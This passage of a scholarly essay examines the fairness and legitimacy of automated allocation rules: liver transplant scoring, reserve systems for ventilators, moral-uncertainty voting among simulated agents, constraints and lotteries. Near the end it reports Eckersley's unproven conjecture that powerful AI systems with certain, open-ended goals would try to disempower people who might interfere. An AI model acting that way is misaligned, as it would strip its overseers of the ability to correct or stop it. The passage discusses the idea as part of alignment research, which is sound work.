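The benefit score gives no weight to quality of life. One patient told PSC Support about an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible, and another had planned suicide after two years on the list. If neither patient was likely to die soon, this suffering added nothing to their scores.

The score also doesn't account for what patients deserve. Many younger patients were born with their disease, so some patients resent losing out to people whose drinking damaged their livers. Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation favours utilitarian aims because they are easier to calculate, and that no committee would want to set the penalty for drinking. They don't reject utilitarian rules, but think the public should choose them democratically.

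A formula that ignores past injustice can add to the harm, because the injustice may already have distorted the data. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated Black patients as needing less help. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

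Leaving a factor out can also be the right decision. Many doctors refuse to regard drinkers as less deserving, and a quality-of-life score could disadvantage disabled patients. Designers can handle a concern separately, as Allegheny County does with domestic violence. The liver scheme sends about 10% of the livers at this stage, chosen at random, to patients with less common conditions, including severe itching. It ranks these patients by waiting time instead of predicted survival, but someone still has to decide what share of the livers to set aside for them.

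### Is human discretion any better?

Defenders of automated policy reply that people also apply disputed principles, but less consistently and less openly. In the early 1960s, for example, an anonymous committee in Seattle decided which patients would get scarce dialysis treatment, considering factors such as income, marital status and church membership. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had an 88% chance of success with one judge and a 5% chance with another in the same court.

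Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software can make unfairness easier to prove. An investigator can change one fact about an applicant, run the program again and compare the results. Nobody can do that with a judge, who may also give sincere but mistaken reasons for a decision.

The liver scheme supports part of this argument, though an audit helps only if outsiders have access and officials act on what they find. Harrison's calculator let outsiders test the score in a way they could never have tested the decisions of seven teams of doctors. But the scheme had been running for five years when the letter on cancer appeared, and the patient group that identified the age problem in 2015 did not get it fixed.

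Discretion has also protected some of the patients who do badly on the score. Doctors at each centre still choose who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its members. The protection is imperfect, because these livers are about twice as likely to fail. In the three years that NHS Blood and Transplant described, 68% of the transplants for people aged 17 to 39 came by routes other than the score, though some of these were emergencies, which have their own list.

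Narayanan and colleagues note that people can take several aims into account more easily than software can, especially when the aims are hard to measure. The case for automation is therefore strongest when the formula is public and allows justified exceptions. A secret formula without appeals loses the main advantages of both automated and human decisions, because outsiders can't check it and doctors can't correct it.

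### When is a disputed rule legitimate?

Even if a score is accurate and public, it needs backing from someone with the right to impose it on people who reject its principle. Philosophers call this requirement *legitimacy*. A rule can be legitimate without being the best one. For example, a citizen who voted against a tax law may still accept it as legitimate.

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Reuben Binns applies Rawls's idea of *public reason* to the problem. This is the idea that people who hold power should justify their rules with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. For the liver scheme, "we only had five years of data" explains the limit but gives Nadia little reason to accept it. She could accept the reason that longer predictions are too unreliable to decide who lives, if it is true.

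Public reason is better at ruling out bad justifications than at choosing among good ones. Citizens could reasonably defend need, utility or benefit, and either a five-year or a twenty-year limit. Critics also ask who decides which citizens count as reasonable. Binns's test is still useful because it requires officials to give a justification that others can examine.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could endorse as fair, rather than for the one true moral theory. Designers might start from widely shared values, such as human rights, ask what principles people would choose without knowing their own position in society, or use democratic procedures. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel adds that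 systems shaping a society's main institutions should meet Rawls's standards of justice, which give special attention to the worst off.

One objection is that Rawls's principles are in dispute, as Harsanyi's attack shows. Another is that Rawls did not mean them for decisions about treating patients. Gabriel could answer that a national allocation scheme is much closer to an institution than to a bedside decision, which seems right. But it remains unclear whether the worst off is Colin, who is closer to death, or Nadia, who would die much younger.

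In his work on "automatic authorities", Seth Lazar separates three questions about power: what it is for, how people exercise it and who has the right to exercise it. Using power for a good purpose doesn't settle the other two, so a liver score could save lives and still lack legitimacy. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Lazar argues that officials owe an explanation to the whole political community as well as to the person affected. A private explanation to Meredith would not have been enough, because other citizens also need to judge whether the health service is using its power properly.

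Philosophers who judge institutions by their results, such as Richard Arneson, would object that a more legitimate system can save fewer lives. If a secret score saved more patients than a public one, they would see little reason to publish it. Secrecy probably made the liver scheme's results worse, since more openness might have exposed the cancer error sooner. In Boston, legitimacy and good results did conflict, because public protest stopped a plan that would have let most teenagers sleep later. Lazar's view implies that a community may sometimes have to accept a worse result in order to govern itself. A worse result is easier to accept for school hours, which a city can change the following year, than for a liver that goes to the wrong patient.

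## Can a system act without settling on one criterion?

When people reasonably dispute a principle, a designer may try to build a system that does not depend on it. Several methods can narrow the disagreement considerably, but each still requires somebody to choose. The system could discard only the options that every side would reject, offer officials several policies, divide the resource among rival claims, or average over rival moral theories. It could also enforce a few firm limits and draw lots for the rest.

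### Discarding what every criterion rejects

Suppose the housing department, choosing among A (10, 10, 1), B (7, 6, 4) and C (5, 5, 5), receives another proposal, F, with benefits of (8, 4, 4). No other option dominates F, because F gives group 1 more than B or C does and group 3 more than A does. The department can still reject F without choosing a criterion. To do so, it sorts each option's benefits from lowest to highest and compares the running totals.

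| Option | Lowest benefit | Lowest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 | 21 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 17 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| F | 4 | 8 | 16 |

B's running totals are never lower than F's, and two are higher. By a standard result in economics, B therefore ranks at least as high as F under every criterion that is efficient and symmetric and never counts a transfer to a worse-off group as a loss. These criteria include the sum, the product, the minimum and every generalised Gini criterion.

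The same test cannot choose among A, B and C. A has the largest total benefit but the lowest minimum, and C has the reverse. Elimination removes the options that nobody has a good reason to defend, but it cannot settle disagreements about how much the worst off should count.

Echenique and colleagues reach a similar point in their model of a ventilator shortage. A hospital can divide its ventilators between stronger and weaker patients in many ways, but people argue about two policies, which are to treat as many of the stronger patients as possible first or as many of the weaker ones. Every other policy in the model is dominated by one of these two. If there are nearly enough ventilators for everyone, the choice between them becomes easy, because the average hardly differs and the weaker patients do better under the second.

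Agreement among criteria is also only as convincing as the scores they use. Fernández Salguero warns that the computer planner's win under all 25 sets of weights can mean either that the planner is robust or that the structure of the comparison consistently favors it. For example, the planner's program raises essential supplies towards 94% of demand when capacity permits, and the benchmark counts unmet essential demand among its losses.

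### Offering several policies

A designer can also prepare several policies and let officials pick one. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, look for a small set of policies, called a *portfolio*, that works well for every power mean from the minimum to the ordinary average. For each of these criteria, at least one policy in the portfolio must achieve at least α times the best attainable value, where α is a quality factor between 0 and 1.

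In the housing example, the best one-option portfolio is B, which always achieves at least 80% of the best value. The best two-option portfolio is A and C, which raises the figure to about 90%. B is left out because A or C is always a fairly good substitute. An official who saw only this pair would not learn that a compromise existed.

Kim and colleagues prove that the number of policies needed is at most proportional to

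ln κ / ln(1/α),

where κ is the highest possible reward at any step divided by the lowest. The proof uses the fact that raising p, the exponent in the power mean, never lowers an outcome's value. A policy that is best at one p therefore has at least the same value at any higher p, and it stays within a factor α of the best until the best value has grown by a factor of 1/α. Over the whole range, the best value can grow by at most a factor of κ, so a limited number of policies is enough. This guarantee requires every reward to be above zero. If some patients might get nothing at all, κ has no finite value and the limit disappears.

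They tested the method on a simulated taxi, aid after a simulated disaster, and a health programme in India run by the charity ARMMAN. The programme sends automated voice messages about maternal and child health, and its staff can telephone only some of the recipients each week. No portfolio needed more than ten policies. In the health programme, a single policy achieved at least 92.4% of the best value for every criterion they checked, and two achieved 98.2%. Two policies picked at random managed 54.5% on average. (The best value here means the best among a fixed collection of trained policies, so a better policy may exist outside it.)

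These figures suggest that the choice of p mattered little in the health programme, at least as measured by the criteria themselves. But a small loss in value can still matter a great deal to some people. In the housing example, C achieves 91% of B's value under the power mean that corresponds to the product, yet group 1 loses two of its seven units if C replaces B. Officials still have to pick a policy from the portfolio, but they can see what each one would do for people of different ages and levels of education, which is easier to discuss than the value of p.

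In their work on Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues let users set the weights. One neural network learns many policies at once, and a user selects one by entering a list of weights. The researchers train every policy on a generalised Gini criterion, so a user can decide how strongly to favour whichever species is doing worse, but cannot choose the product criterion. They test the settings (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), but the first and last are the same criterion, because the larger weight always goes to the lower score.

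The number of policies can also be a problem. Their most flexible method found about 15 undominated policies on average in the conservation task and 51 in the online store. Few officials could compare 51 policies carefully, so a small portfolio like the one Kim and colleagues propose would be more useful to them.

Siddique and colleagues' method for steering an agent after training postpones the decision further, because an agency can change the steering strength, λ, at any time. However, the designers fix the Gini criterion when they train the steering network, so an agency that wants a different criterion needs a new network.

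The meaning of λ also varies from step to step, because the method rescales the fairness estimates at each step to have the same spread. If two actions have estimates of 5.00 and 5.01, the system pushes towards the second as hard as it would if the estimates were 1 and 9. An official who sets λ therefore isn't setting a rate of exchange between fairness and the total.

### Separate shares for separate claims

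In March 2020, as hospitals in northern Italy were rationing intensive care, leading bioethicists urged health services to balance several ethical values instead of relying on one. Many American hospitals already had a points system for this. It gave each patient one to four points each for organ failure, other illnesses and age, and patients with the lowest totals went first. This system again used equal weights, so turning 41 added one point to a patient's total, the same as moving from the mildest band of organ failure to the next.

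*Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) traces many of the problems with such systems to their use of a single ranking for every unit. Minnesota and New York, for instance, considered putting key workers first because they take risks for others and can help more people once they recover. Both states dropped the idea because key workers might then take every ventilator, which can happen when the group ranked first for one unit is ranked first for all of them.

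A *reserve system* divides the supply into categories. Officials decide how many units each category gets and who has priority within it. They might reserve some ventilators for key workers and leave the rest open to everyone in order of medical priority. The points system is a reserve system with only one category. India uses reserves to allocate government jobs, and Chicago uses them to allocate places at its selective high schools.

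According to Pathak and colleagues, a health service can use reserves to respect several values without combining them into one measure. But many people qualify for more than one category, so officials must decide which category to fill first. Suppose a hospital has four ventilators, two of them reserved for key workers. Six patients need one, and patients with higher scores have higher medical priority.

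| Patient | Score | Reserved units filled first | Open units filled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key worker 1 | 90 | Reserved | Open |
| Key worker 2 | 85 | Reserved | Open |
| Other patient 1 | 80 | Open | None |
| Other patient 2 | 75 | Open | None |
| Key worker 3 | 50 | None | Reserved |
| Key worker 4 | 45 | None | Reserved |

If the hospital fills the reserved units first, the four ventilators go to the same patients as they would with no reserve. If it fills the open units first, key workers get all four, which is the result New York wanted to avoid. Depending on the order, the same 50% share can give key workers no advantage or put one with a score of 45 ahead of a patient with a score of 80.

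In this example, a group does better when the hospital fills its category later. Pathak and colleagues prove that filling it later never hurts a group if there are at most five categories, nobody belongs to more than one favoured group and any leftover units go to other patients. They also give a counterexample with six categories, where filling a group's category one place later reduces the number of its members who get a unit from three to two. Officials with a complicated system therefore can't assume that filling a category later won't hurt the group, and few members of the public would think to ask about the order.

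Shares and processing order can have much the same effect as weights, but a weight sets how much a claim counts without limiting how many units it can take, as a reserve does. In the example, 40 extra points for being a key worker would have the same effect as filling the open units first. If many more key workers fell ill, however, the bonus could give them every ventilator week after week. Under a reserve, they could win the open units only on their medical scores.

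This makes reserves attractive when people fear losing everything. A group that would never accept a 40-point bonus for its rivals might agree to give them a fifth of the supply. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020) present reserves as a middle ground for disputes such as the one over medical workers in *Leaving No Ethical Value Behind*, an early version of the proposal. They also warn that the processing order needs attention.

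In *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), Sönmez reports that the team persuaded many officials and experts to support or adopt reserves for vaccines and treatments during the pandemic. Sönmez helped design the system, so is not a neutral judge of it, but its adoption shows that it was practical. Its fairness depended on the share reserved for each category, and the theory of reserves includes no method for choosing those shares.

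### Averaging over moral theories

Another approach treats disagreement about ethics like uncertainty about facts. The designer gives each moral theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct, and picks the option x with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*,

C₁W₁(x) + C₂W₂(x) + … + CₙWₙ(x),

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ(x) is the score that option x gets under it. This is a weighted sum with theories in place of objectives, and it depends on the units in the same way.

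Suppose the housing department is equally confident in two theories, one that judges options by total benefit and one that judges them by the lowest benefit. It can then add the two theories' scores for each option without weighting them.

| Scores added | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit and lowest benefit | 22 | 21 | 20 | A |
| Average benefit and lowest benefit | 8 | 9.67 | 10 | C |
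| Both theories scaled from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 1 | B |
| Both divided by standard deviation | −0.04 | 0.12 | −0.09 | B |
| The same, with D (0, 0, 1) on the list | 0.27 | 1.19 | 1.41 | C |

The last two rows measure each score from its theory's average. Total and average benefit give the same ranking, so the first two rows combine the same two theories. The result still changes from A to C because the scores for average benefit are smaller.

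The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord favour *variance normalisation*, the method in the fourth row, which makes a theory's influence depend on its credence and not on its units. As with objectives, adding an option that nobody wants can still change which option wins.

Nick Bostrom has suggested imagining a *moral parliament* instead. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the credence given to it, and the delegates bargain and vote. Delegates can give way on decisions that matter little under their theory in return for support on those that matter more.

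Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested a voting method of this kind on simulated agents facing the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent switches it to another track, where it will hit one. They used two theories, a utilitarian one that counts all harm equally and a rule-based one that counts only the harm the agent causes. Each theory has its own learning program with a fixed budget of votes, which the system multiplies by the theory's credence.

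When there was only one decision to make, both programs learned to use all their votes on it, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row, the programs saved some votes in case the second was more serious. The method had more trouble with a dilemma that offered a compromise.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score |
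|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Switch the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so that it hits X people | −X | 0 |

If X is large, the switch is close to the best action under both theories. But apart from a few stray results, the agent always pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had the higher credence.

Ecoffet and Lehman then removed the strategic voting by using variance normalisation to calculate the votes from each theory's scores. They divided by the average variance over all the situations the agent meets, so that a theory has more influence when more is at stake. The agent now chose the switch when the two credences were close. But adding a "doomsday" button that neither theory would ever recommend made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously acted.

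A single decision with ten people on the track shows why. Switching and doing nothing score −1 and −10 under the utilitarian theory, and −1 and 0 under the rule-based one. With only these two actions, normalisation makes the theories' preferences equally strong, so the agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. The doomsday button scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the rule-based one. When it is added as a third action, the normalised gap between switching and doing nothing is only 0.06 under utilitarianism but 0.22 under the rule-based theory, so the agent switches only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 77%.

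Equal budgets and equal variance are both ways to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, but they led to different actions. A designer who wants theories to have equal influence must therefore decide what equal influence means, and equal weights raise the same problem for objectives. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, likewise objects that imaginary parliaments still contain a version of the exchange-rate problem.

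Credences have one advantage over equal weights. They must add up to 1, so a designer who lists two versions of utilitarianism can split its credence between them instead of doubling its influence. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking the credences from the designer's beliefs or a survey. But a designer's confidence is a poor basis for deciding in a public system, because a designer who is 90% sure that the sum criterion is correct has no more right to impose it than one who is 60% sure.

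### Leaving the system uncertain

Eckersley thinks that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not have a complete ranking of outcomes at all. The argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, most of them by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One theorem concerns four principles that many people find plausible:

1. Some population whose members are all equally and extremely well off is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members' lives are barely worth living.
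2. Making everyone in that population slightly better off, and adding many extra people with lives barely worth living, does not make things worse.
3. If enough people are added, it would be at least as good for everyone in the enlarged population to have the same low level of welfare, slightly above that of the added people.
4. It would be better still for everyone in that equal population to be a little better off.

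The last three principles together imply that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than the extremely well-off one. This contradicts the first principle, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all four.

Eckersley proposes letting the system be unsure which principle fails. At least one of the four must be wrong in any consistent ranking, so their probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be 25% or more. A system therefore can't consistently be nearly certain of all four. In a conflict among n principles, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being wrong.

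The theorem is a weaker reason for a system to remain uncertain about its criterion in a housing department or a hospital. It concerns comparisons between populations of different sizes, while these organisations usually allocate benefits among people who already exist. The sum, the product and leximin each rank such allocations consistently, and the dispute is over which to use. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other aims, such as freedom and knowledge, but does not prove that they exist.

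An uncertain system still has to act. Eckersley suggests asking a human supervisor, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option or doing nothing, among other options, and concedes that none is ideal. A system could take the action most likely to be best if it leads the next by a set margin, and ask for help otherwise. This rule is sensible when cases are rare and supervisors have time. In the housing example, however, the supervisor would face the same choice among A, B and C, and doing nothing would leave the homes empty. The designer also has to set the margin, which determines how many decisions the system refers to people.

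Eckersley conjectures that powerful systems with completely certain, open-ended goals would almost always try to disempower anyone who might interfere, while systems with uncertain goals would usually tolerate them. The conjecture remains unproven, but if it is true, uncertainty would be valuable even when it does not help a system choose an option.

### Constraints before totals

A designer who thinks some claims should never be traded away can turn them into constraints. The system discards every option that violates a constraint, then applies its criterion to the rest. For example, the housing department could require a minimum benefit for every group and then maximise the total.

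| Minimum benefit for every group | Options allowed | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | A, B, C | A |
| More than 1, up to 4 | B, C | B |
| More than 4, up to 5 | C | C |
| More than 5 | None | None |

The choice of minimum now determines which option wins, as the department's choice of criterion did before, and each option can still win. Raising the minimum from 1 to 4 reduces total benefit by 4 units, and raising it from 4 to 5 reduces it by another 2. A minimum of 4.01 would exclude B because one group falls short by a hundredth of a unit, however much the other groups would lose without B.

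Constraints are easiest to defend when there is an independent reason for the limit. For example, Okada's rule that no region should do worse in a shared organ scheme than on its own bases the limit on what the regions could have without the scheme. A ban on using race to rank applicants needs no numerical threshold. But many rights concern risks, which a system can rarely reduce to zero. An ambulance service cannot promise that its vehicles will never injure anyone, so it has to decide how much danger to accept to arrive sooner. It must also decide what to do when constraints conflict and rule out every option.

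### Drawing lots among close cases

When several people have about equally good claims, a system can draw lots. *Lottery or Triage?*, a study of public preferences, reports that an influential 2020 article in the New England Journal of Medicine recommended random selection, rather than first come, first served, among Covid-19 patients with similar prognoses. New York's 2015 ventilator guidelines also use a lottery when there are too few ventilators for everyone in a priority tier. Lotteries are otherwise rare in medicine, though Oregon once used one to allocate places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

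Drawing lots gives everyone in the draw a chance and leaves no room for favouritism. It also avoids treating a tiny difference in a rough prediction as a reason to let one person live and another die. Some disability advocates would go further and replace detailed triage rules with random selection, because they think ranking patients by their chance of survival discriminates against disabled people. But a ventilator may then go to someone it can barely help while someone it would almost certainly save goes without.

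If the lottery is only for close cases, somebody has to define "close". Suppose three patients have survival chances of 80%, 76% and 72%, and the hospital counts a gap of up to 5 percentage points as close. The first two are close and so are the last two, but the first and third are not, so it is unclear who should enter the draw. Fixed bands avoid this problem, but then a patient just below a boundary loses to one just above it.

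Drawing lots among criteria does not avoid the choice either. If the housing department picks at random from the sum, the product and the minimum, A, B and C each have a one-in-three chance. Adding leximin to the list raises C's chance to a half, because leximin also chooses C. The department therefore has to decide whether to count the minimum and leximin as two criteria or one.

A lottery can also give some people better odds than others, and the size of that advantage is another weight that somebody has to set. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* describes how a large American health system allocated a scarce Covid-19 treatment by a lottery that favoured people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. People from these neighbourhoods became more likely to be selected and to receive the drug, and more Black patients were selected than under equal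 odds. Among the patients selected, however, Black patients were less likely to get the drug, so their odds of treatment differed from their odds in the lottery.
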